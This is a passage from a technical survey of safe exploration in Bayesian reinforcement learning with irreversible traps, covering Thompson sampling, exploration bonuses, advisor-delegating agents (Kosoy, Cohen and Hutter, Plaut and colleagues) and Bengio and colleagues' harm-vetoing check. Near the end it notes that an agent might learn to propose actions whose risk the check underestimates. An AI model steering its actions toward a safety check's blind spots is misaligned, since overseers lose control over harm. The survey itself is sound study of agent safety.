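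Thompson sampling is easy to compute in the clause problem but can do far worse than tossing coins. Suppose there are 100 clauses that share no variables, and every condition requires its variable to be true. Setting all 300 variables to true guarantees success. An agent that draws clause 37 and keeps that draw needs only one of the clause's three variables to be true, and the other 299 variables make no difference under that hypothesis. If its planner sets irrelevant variables to false by default, the agent succeeds only if clause 37 is the right one, which has a 1 per cent chance. Redrawing the clause before setting each variable raises this to about 3 per cent. Setting irrelevant variables to true would solve this formula but fail on the opposite one, in which every condition requires its variable to be false.

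### The same task without the trap

If the trap is replaced with a return to the start, an agent that fails can set the variables again. It can set them all to true on the first pass and all to false on the second. Every clause contains at least one condition that holds on one of those passes, so the agent always reaches the goal by the end of the second. Finding the quickest plan may still be hard, but a patient agent loses very little by using this slow one.

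Thompson sampling also succeeds eventually, because each failed pass rules out at least the clause drawn for that pass. In the example with 100 clauses, it needs about 50 passes on average and at most 100.

More generally, if no hypothesis contains a trap, PSRL's average reward approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy as the task gets longer. PSRL also runs in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of MDPs, because the agent only updates one probability per MDP and solves one MDP per draw. This is feasible only if the list is reasonably short. An environment with 20 unknown yes-or-no facts would need a list of more than a million MDPs.

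The clause construction shows that no comparable result holds for a list of MDPs once traps are allowed, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method can then always come close to the Bayes-optimal value, however long the task lasts. Thompson sampling is easy to compute because it doesn't compare hypotheses. In a recoverable environment, the agent can compare them through trial and error, but after entering a trap it may be unable to try again.

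### Planning for the worst environment

A planner with no reliable prior can look for the policy with the best worst-case result across environments, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in the trap bandit. Several recent papers study how hard it is to find this policy. Their results don't apply directly to the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises an average, but they show that dropping the prior doesn't generally make planning easy.

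In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment is one of several POMDPs. They argue that a policy can do well on average under an arbitrary prior and still do badly in one of the candidates. Finding the best worst-case result over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as solving a single POMDP over a limited number of steps.

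The agent may now have to choose at random. Suppose a formula has three variables and all eight possible clauses. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so any fixed plan fails if that clause is the right one. Setting each variable by a coin toss succeeds with probability 7/8, whichever clause is the right one. Brice and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to mix more fixed plans than there are environments.

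Bovy and colleagues examine which simpler kinds of problem become harder when there are several possible environments. A single known MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but with several possible MDPs the worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete. It is also PSPACE-complete when the agent knows how its environment behaves and is unsure only which observation goes with which state. For deterministic POMDPs, the problem remains NP-complete even with several possible POMDPs, because choosing one of them at random gives another, larger deterministic POMDP.

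Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, study the problem of deciding whether an agent can get its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes in every environment. This problem is PSPACE-complete in general but takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. When the agent can't get arbitrarily close to 1, even estimating the highest probability of success it can guarantee is NP-hard with only two environments.

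One of their examples is a guessing game with a trap. Someone has removed one card from a pack of 52. On each turn the agent may look at a random card and put it back, or name the missing card. A wrong guess loses the game for good. The agent can keep looking until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 turns on average, and then name the missing one. The trap makes planning no harder here because looking is safe and unlimited. In the clause problem every test uses up a variable, so the agent can't gather all the information before deciding.

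### Planning with a sample of hypotheses

If exact planning is infeasible, an agent has to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, and the approximation may lose the caution that made the policy attractive. Planning with a limited number of drawn models is one way this can happen. The chance that 500 draws all miss a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is

$$(1-0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

Suppose this hypothesis says that the locked door leads to a trap with a reward of $-1{,}000$ per step. Opening the door is then worth about 0, and staying is worth 0.5. A planner whose draws all miss the trap values opening at 1 and opens the door. If a single draw includes the trap, the planner estimates the trap's probability as 1 in 500, which is too high, so it values opening at about $-1$ and stays.

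Drawing a new sample before every step makes the agent more likely to open the door. Staying gives it no evidence, so each new sample has the same 61 per cent chance of missing the trap. After five steps, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of having opened the door, which an exact planner would never do. The agent has the same fault as Thompson sampling, even though it averages over hundreds of hypotheses for each decision.

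More draws reduce the chance of missing any particular danger. With about 4,600, the chance of missing this trap falls to 1 per cent. The 60,000 simulations that BAMCP ran for each action in one of the earlier experiments would almost never miss it, but they would miss a danger of 1 in a million 94 per cent of the time. If the loss is large enough, the agent should keep the door shut even when the danger is that rare.

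A designer who knows which hypotheses are dangerous can make the planner draw them more often and give each of those draws less weight in the average. For example, the planner could draw the trap half the time and give each of those draws 1/999 the weight of any other draw. The average stays correct, and the trap is practically certain to be in the sample. This protects the agent only from dangers that the designer has identified.

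### Bonuses for actions the agent has rarely tried

Another approach replaces planning over future beliefs with a reward for exploring. Kolter and Ng proposed it in *Near-Bayesian exploration in polynomial time* (2009). Their agent plans as though its beliefs would never change, like a greedy Bayesian agent, but it adds a bonus to the reward of each action:

$$R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, including the imaginary trials that make up its prior, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Kolter and Ng prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is nearly as good as the Bayes-optimal one after a polynomial number of steps.

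The bonus makes the agent optimistic again. The proof uses $\beta = 2H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most $H$ in that time. With $H = 100$, the bonus for trying an action exceeds any possible loss until the agent has tried it about 200 times. At the locked door, the bonus for staying shrinks as the agent stays, but the bonus for opening does not, so the agent eventually opens the door.

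This doesn't violate the guarantee, which compares the agent with a Bayes-optimal agent that starts from the same state with the same beliefs. Once both are in the trap, they do equally badly. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness, although Kolter and Ng's theorem also limits how long the agent may take.

A smaller bonus preserves some caution because the agent still weighs harm by its probability and size. Suppose the bonus adds 1 to the value of opening the door. If the trap has a probability of 90 per cent and gives a reward of 0, the bonus raises that value from 0.10 to 1.10 and the agent goes in. If the trap has a probability of 1 per cent and gives a reward of $-1{,}000$, the bonus raises the value only from $-9.01$ to $-8.01$ and the agent stays out. The bonus agent is therefore safer than a pure optimist when the expected loss is large. But the bonus still favours actions the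 agent has rarely tried, even when it could never use what it learned.

In *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) make the agent optimistic about where its actions lead instead of adding to the reward. The planner acts as if it had made extra favourable observations. Suppose its beliefs about the door are equivalent to one visit that led to the better room and nine that led to the trap. Ten imaginary visits to the better room would raise the probability of a good outcome from 1/10 to 11/20. If the trap gives a reward of 0, opening the door then looks better than staying.

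Optimism is much less dangerous when it applies only to values the planner has not yet calculated, as in BAMCP's simulations. Lee and colleagues' method starts with high estimates for combinations of state, belief and action that it hasn't examined, and lowers them as it collects samples. It can cap each estimate at the action's value under the most favourable hypothesis that is still possible. The method computes its policy in advance, using models of the candidate MDPs, so it can correct an overestimate before the agent acts. Kolter and Ng's agent has to try the action in the real environment to correct an overestimate.

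### How soon the agent is sure to know the truth

Arumugam and Singh look for cases in which exact planning is easier. Once an agent knows which MDP it is in, it can simply follow the optimal policy for that MDP. They define the information horizon as the first step by which the agent is certain which MDP it is in, whatever policy it follows. A planner needs to consider beliefs only up to that step.

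Suppose there are ten hypotheses, ten physical states and 1,000 steps, and the planner rounds beliefs to the nearest tenth. If the agent is certain to know the truth by step 20, planning takes about fifty times less computation than tracking beliefs to the end. The remaining computation still depends on the number of beliefs, so learning the truth early makes a long task easier to plan but doesn't remove the underlying difficulty.

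The locked-door example gets no benefit. The information horizon is infinite if even one policy might never reveal the truth, and an agent that stays in the first room learns nothing. The horizon remains infinite even when the agent can learn everything in one step by inspecting the door. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that considering every policy may be too strict, and suggest limiting the measure to a smaller set of policies.

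They also propose making the problem smaller by merging similar beliefs. The planner chooses a set of representative beliefs so that every belief is within a distance $\delta$ of one of them. The set always includes certainty in each hypothesis. Merging can make an infinite information horizon finite, because the planner treats an agent that is almost certain as if it were certain. Lee and colleagues use a similar shortcut, replacing nearly certain beliefs with certain ones.

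The shortcut is risky when the remaining doubt concerns a catastrophe. A belief that gives the trap a probability of 1 in 1,000 differs by only 0.001 from certainty that the door is safe. A planner that treats these two beliefs as the same opens the door every time, whereas the planner with 500 draws had a 39 per cent chance of drawing the trap at least once on each attempt.

Arumugam and Singh do limit the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a task of $H$ steps, they prove that merging reduces the agent's expected total reward from step $h$ onwards by at most

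$$4\delta(H-h)(H-h+1)^2$$

For 100 steps and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound on the loss at the first step is 3,960. The agent can't earn more than 100 in total, so this guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 1 in 4 million, and smaller still if the rewards had a larger range. The bound is a valid reason not to merge too much, but a planner that followed it would have to keep an enormous number of beliefs.

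More recent methods train a neural network to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. The network in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) learns gradually as the agent acts, and its policy converges to the Bayes-optimal one if training fully optimises it. The researchers tested it on a search-and-rescue task based on the tiger problem, in which an agent must open one of two doors, knowing that one hides a tiger, and can listen first for a small penalty. Their network solved the task, while idealised versions of two earlier methods failed because they could not learn Bayes-optimal policies. A learned approximation can therefore still check before an irreversible choice, at least when the danger is common, as it is in the original tiger problem, where each door is equally likely to hide the tiger.

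## Adding an advisor or a safety check to posterior-based agents

An agent that can't compute the Bayes-optimal policy can still avoid traps if it can ask an advisor who knows where the traps are. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) added this option to posterior sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows its optimal policy, as in PSRL, but lets the advisor choose whenever it can't show that the next action is safe. The regret bound covers environments that contain traps and never restart.

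No bound of this kind is possible without such help. An agent that can't tell in advance which action leads to a trap has linear regret in at least one possible environment, as in Adelman and colleagues' choice between A and B.

### When the agent delegates

In Kosoy's setting, each hypothesis describes the advisor as well as the environment. It gives the probability of every transition and the probability that the advisor would take each action in each state. There are $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely at first, and finitely many states and actions. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The agent works as follows:

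1. It draws a hypothesis from its posterior and keeps it for $T$ steps.
2. At each step, it finds the best action under the drawn hypothesis. It then checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers.
3. If so, the agent takes the action itself. If not, it delegates, which means that the advisor acts and the agent watches.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and on whatever the advisor did, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

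If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis before the $T$ steps are over, it takes any action that passes the check and delegates when none does.

The check relies on two assumptions about the advisor. In every state, the advisor takes only actions that preserve the best long-run value still attainable, and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls such an advisor "$\varepsilon$-sane". A safe advisor can still perform poorly. For example, in a bandit, where no action does lasting harm, an advisor that picks arms at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would learn nothing useful, so the regret bound requires the agent to do better than its advisor.

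In the locked-door example, suppose the advisor never opens a door that leads to the trap and, when asked, opens a door to the better room with probability 0.2. Staying counts as safe in both cases, because the door will still be there later. As before, the agent starts with 90 per cent belief that the door leads to the trap, although Kosoy's theorem assumes equal probabilities. When the agent draws the trap hypothesis, it stays without asking. When it draws the better-room hypothesis, it would open the door if acting alone. But the advisor would never open the door if it led to the trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

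If the advisor opens the door, the agent ends up in the better room. If the advisor stays, the agent's belief in the better room falls from 10 per cent to about 8. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent discards the better-room hypothesis and stops asking after the advisor has stayed eleven times. The agent never enters the trap, and if the better room exists, it has a 9 per cent chance of missing it. With a new draw at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's value is about 0.53, compared with 0.13 for ordinary Thompson sampling and 0.50 for never opening the door.

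The agent learns from the advisor's refusals because its hypotheses link the advisor's behaviour to what is behind the door, so that link must be reliable. If a hypothesis gave the advisor even a one-in-a-million chance of opening a door to the trap, opening that door would pass the agent's check under that hypothesis, and the agent could open it without asking.

### How the proof manages without the no-traps assumption

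Ouyang and colleagues limited the damage from a bad state by assuming that the agent could always find its way back. Kosoy limits it by restricting the agent's actions. Let $V^0(s)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$ in the limit of a very patient agent, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action is safe in state $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^0(s') \mid s,a\big] = V^0(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Opening a door to the trap lowers $V^0$ from 0.5 to 0, so it isn't safe. Waiting outside the better room leaves $V^0$ at 1.

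As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it and the advisor take only safe actions, so the average of $V^0$ does not change, however badly the agent chooses among those actions. At a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a state differs from $V^0$ by at most $(1-\gamma)\,t$, where $t$ measures how much value a recoverable mistake can lose, much like the span $H$ in Ouyang and colleagues' bound. An agent that ends an interval in a worse state than necessary therefore loses at most $2(1-\gamma)\,t$ on average. Discounting makes all but about the first $1/((1-\gamma)T)$ intervals negligible, so the total loss is of order $t/T$.

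The remaining regret comes from rewards within the intervals, and the proof bounds it using the information the agent gains. The agent starts with $\ln N$ units of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. On average, each delegation reduces this uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$, because some of the surviving hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

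Discarding hypotheses complicates this, because the agent might discard the true one and lose its protection. The proof first assumes a signal that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it. It then shows that the real agent needs this signal with probability at most about $\eta N$, and adds that to the regret.

With suitable choices of $T$ and $\eta$, the regret under every hypothesis is at most

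$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ is the average of $t$ over the hypotheses. Regret here is on the scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 1. The number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 16 times longer, the bound on regret halves and the number of delegations doubles, so an ever smaller share of the agent's choices needs the advisor.

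The bound is very loose. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $C = 1$ and no recoverable mistakes that lose reward, it allows a regret of 1, the largest possible, until the horizon reaches about 28 million steps. The agent must also compute its posterior over a finite list of hypotheses that contains the true one, and the designer must set $T$ and $\eta$ in advance for a particular discount factor.

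### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues had concluded from their theorem on destroyed or incapacitated agents that an agent should leave exploration to a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that does this. The agent's hypotheses can be any countable class of environments that contains the true one, as in Leike and colleagues' theorem on Thompson sampling.

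At each step the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected return among those hypotheses is highest:

$$\pi^\beta \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu(\pi)$$

$\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of hypotheses the agent kept, which the posterior determines. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit also maximised a worst case, but its designers chose the set of possibilities by hand.

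Pessimism alone would stop the agent from exploring, so it needs a rule for when to let the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter use Thompson sampling to decide this. The agent samples one hypothesis about the environment and another about the mentor's policy, then computes the value the mentor would get if both were true. If this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0.

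Thompson sampling is much less dangerous in this role, because an over-optimistic draw makes the agent ask a mentor a question instead of walking through the door, as it did in the locked-door example. A mentor who knows about the trap will stay in the room.

Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent. In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability that it asks for help goes to zero. For a wide class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, even if the designer never described it or thought of it.

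The third result works by means of a pessimistic twin. For any event $E$, consider a hypothesis that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards. No observation can count against the twin before $E$ occurs, so with a high enough $\beta$ the agent will probably keep it in the set. Any policy about to cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds a policy with a higher value or hands the choice to the mentor. If $w_E$ is the twin's prior probability, then

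$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same kind of twin to paralyse an agent. The agent here, unlike theirs, has a mentor who can act when it would otherwise be too cautious to learn anything.

Under this bound, if the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. The agent must then find the worst case over nearly everything it considers possible, which is far beyond any computer when the class of hypotheses is rich. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable. They suggest that the designer can lower the required $\beta$ by letting the mentor act for a while at the start, since the evidence would raise the probability of the true environment and its twins together. Their results on reward and on questions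 are also asymptotic, so they give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or to stop asking.

With a lower $\beta$, the agent can be reckless. Suppose the door has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the trap and $\beta$ is 0.95. The hypothesis that the door leads to the better room has 99 per cent of the posterior, which exceeds $\beta$, so the agent drops the trap hypothesis from its set and opens the door, even if the trap gives a reward of $-1{,}000$ per step.

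The theorem also doesn't distinguish between good and bad events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid being the first to cause a disaster or to do something wonderful. But it doesn't simply imitate its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads pays twice as much. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, because both actions have precedents and heads is clearly better.

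### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Both methods so far need a posterior over complete models of the environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of how similar two situations are. If a mentor approved an action in a similar situation, the action is probably safe now. If no past situation is similar enough, the agent asks the mentor for help.

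In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent wants the product of these probabilities to be nearly as high as the mentor's. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The similarity assumption, which they call local generalisation, is

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

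Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ is a constant. Copying the mentor's answer from situation $x'$ therefore adds little risk if $x'$ is close to $x$. An X-ray with a 3 mm spot probably calls for the same decision as an otherwise identical one with a 3.1 mm spot.

Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in each section is independent of the others. With $L = 1$, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each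 wrong guess adds only 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. An ordinary learning method predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has given that same answer in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the planned number of steps $T$ grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero.

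This covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts while asking fewer and fewer questions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states. They believe this is the first such result for infinite state spaces.

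The proof by Plaut and colleagues splits regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. The second part, which resembles the state regret of Adelman and colleagues, is the dangerous one because a single action can cause it and it can last until the end. The proof bounds this part by treating any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as if it were a catastrophe. The agent can lose at most 1 per step after such a departure, so if the total chance of a departure is $\delta$, the loss is at most about $\delta T$. Since $\delta$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, the average loss per step does too.

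The number of questions depends heavily on $n$, the number of numerical features that describe a situation. It grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ under the 2024 bound and as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ under the later one. The table gives both values for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features describing a situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
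| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

The later bound falls to one question per hundred steps after 100 million steps with one feature, but only after $10^{44}$ steps with ten. The agent becomes self-sufficient in the limit, but with a realistic description of its surroundings, the guarantee would allow it to question its mentor about half the time for longer than anyone could wait. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

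These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, whereas Kosoy's compares the agent with the optimal policy. If the mentor never opens the door to the better room, an agent that also stays outside has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition. Kosoy's guarantee requires the agent to enter the room, so its advisor must sometimes take the optimal action.

### What if there is no competent advisor?

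One objection to all of these agents is that they depend on someone else for their safety. If an advisor already knows how to avoid every trap, the hardest part of the problem has been solved before the agent starts. The agents people worry about most may also have to act in situations where no human has any experience.

Kosoy answers the first part by pointing out that the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so asking a person is easier than specifying a prior. Cohen and Hutter add that mentors needn't be able to recognise danger. A person might not notice that a machine's long, complicated plan would end in disaster, yet never carry out such a plan themselves. A mentor who acts therefore needs less insight than a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in.

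An advisor can be safe without being competent. One that always stays in the first room is safe at the locked door, and any designer could supply it. Cohen and Hutter's agent would then be guaranteed to do at least as well as staying put. For Kosoy's agent, this advisor would fail the second condition whenever the better room exists, since it never takes the optimal action. So a safe but incompetent advisor may be available when an expert isn't, but a less capable advisor gives a weaker guarantee. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as when a surgeon stops halfway through an operation.

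An advisor who is only usually safe causes a different problem. If an advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent that is nearly as safe as its advisor has about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no advisor is almost always safe. That is a reasonable policy for a hospital or a car maker, but it doesn't help someone who has to act anyway.

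In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues agree that a mentor won't always be available. They propose studying agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as someone may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. That would require dangers to come with some warning, which the locked door doesn't. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning.

### Vetoing an action when a plausible hypothesis predicts harm

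A designer without an advisor can still use a separate check to reject dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a check could limit the probability of harm when nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk could hide the correct estimate if only a minority holds it. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but a few far-fetched theories could then block every action. They therefore take the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible.

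The check ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. If the true hypothesis has prior probability $p$ and $\alpha < \delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true hypothesis}) \;\le\; \max_{h \in I^\alpha} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid h)$$

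for every action and at every time. The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely misleads a Bayesian agent badly about the truth. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior, for example. A cut-off below that level will therefore almost always leave the true hypothesis in the set, and the highest risk in the set can't be lower than the true one.

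A simpler version applies when the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The check then uses the harm estimate from the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this estimate is also an upper bound because the posterior concentrates on the truth, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

Suppose the check rejects any action with more than a 5 per cent risk, and the locked door has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the trap. A Thompson sampling agent would choose to open the door on 99 draws in a hundred. A check based on the average risk would allow this because 1 per cent is below the limit. With $\alpha$ at or below 0.01, the check by Bengio and colleagues keeps the trap hypothesis in its set. Opening the door would be certain to cause harm under that hypothesis, so the check always rejects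 the action. It allows an action only if the risk is within the limit under every hypothesis in the set, while Thompson sampling chooses an action using a single drawn hypothesis. A designer can combine the two by using the check to screen the actions the sampler proposes.

The door then stays shut even if the better room is 99 per cent likely, because neither the sampler nor the check gathers more evidence. The cut-off also shares a weakness with $\eta$ in Kosoy's algorithm and $\beta$ in Cohen and Hutter's. All three drop improbable hypotheses, however much harm they predict. A Bayes-optimal agent would keep a one-in-a-million hypothesis in its calculation if the predicted loss were large enough.

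Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a bandit that can explode. It has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and an arm's average reward depends on which of the features are valuable. There are 1,024 possible sets of valuable features, all equally likely at first. A reward above a fixed threshold blows up the bandit and ends the episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

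When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the check rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the check did about as well as one based on the average risk, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler version was about as cautious as the main one with a small $\alpha$.

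This result isn't encouraging for the bound. Each possibility has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem guarantees something only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and at values that low the check rejected nearly everything. At higher values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion. Averaging was a serious alternative here, though the test covers only a small problem in which explosions are common.

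Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it, which would bring back the advisor. Their check also requires efficient ways to estimate the posterior and to search it for a cautious hypothesis, and both results will contain errors. An agent that proposes actions might learn to find those whose risk the check underestimates.

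### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Kosoy has since suggested a principle between optimism and pessimism, under which an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic when resolving the uncertainty could lose a lot. For example, if an untried action can at worst waste a few steps, the agent should assume the best and try it, but it should assume the worst if the only way to find out might destroy value permanently. Kosoy doesn't claim that this leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour, only that it may be a good enough approximation.

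One proposal for applying the principle is to expand the set of safe actions as the agent learns. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe if it were true, including an optimal action for every state. The agent starts by trying random actions that are on every list. As it learns enough to rule out some hypotheses, more actions may be on all the remaining lists, and the agent explores those next.

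If the agent cannot inspect the locked door, staying is the only action on both lists. Staying teaches the agent nothing, so the region never expands and the agent never leaves. If the agent can inspect the door, inspecting is also on both lists because it loses only one step. The agent soon inspects the door, learns where it leads, and goes through if it leads to the better room. The agent needs neither an advisor nor a full Bayes-optimal plan. But something has to supply the lists, and they contain much of what an advisor would know.

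Kosoy outlines an argument that a computer can efficiently check whether this procedure would discover enough safe actions for a given prior. Checking whether any method could safely learn an arbitrary prior is NP-hard, according to Kosoy, as is Bayes-optimal planning with traps. The procedure's regret bounds are an open question. Kosoy also hopes to extend it to mistakes that are reversible but very damaging, such as entering the leaky trap that takes a million steps to escape. The worst such mistake determines the usual regret bounds, even if a sensible agent would never make it.

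A second proposal concerns agents that can't work out the consequences of their own beliefs. Such an agent may be able to compute what its prior predicts after any given sequence of events, but be unable to search all the sequences for the best plan. Kosoy suggests a "metacognitive agent" that experiments on its own predictor. It would run the predictor on imagined histories and form hypotheses about how it behaves, such as that a certain simple rule always picks out safe actions. These experiments use computing time but can't lead into a trap, so the agent can run them freely. It would then plan with the resulting simplified model, using infra-Bayesian methods to allow for what the model leaves out.

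The clause problem, for example, is NP-hard in general but easy when every condition requires its variable to be true. A metacognitive agent would use such patterns when they exist and accept a weaker result when they don't. It could also be wrong about a pattern, in which case a rule that picked out safe actions in every imagined history might fail at a real door.

Kosoy proved a regret bound for the agent with an advisor, but the metacognitive agent is only a sketch. One stated goal is to prove that such an agent would get at least a certain fraction of the Bayes-optimal value, and that no polynomial-time algorithm could do much better. Kosoy only speculated about how to do this.
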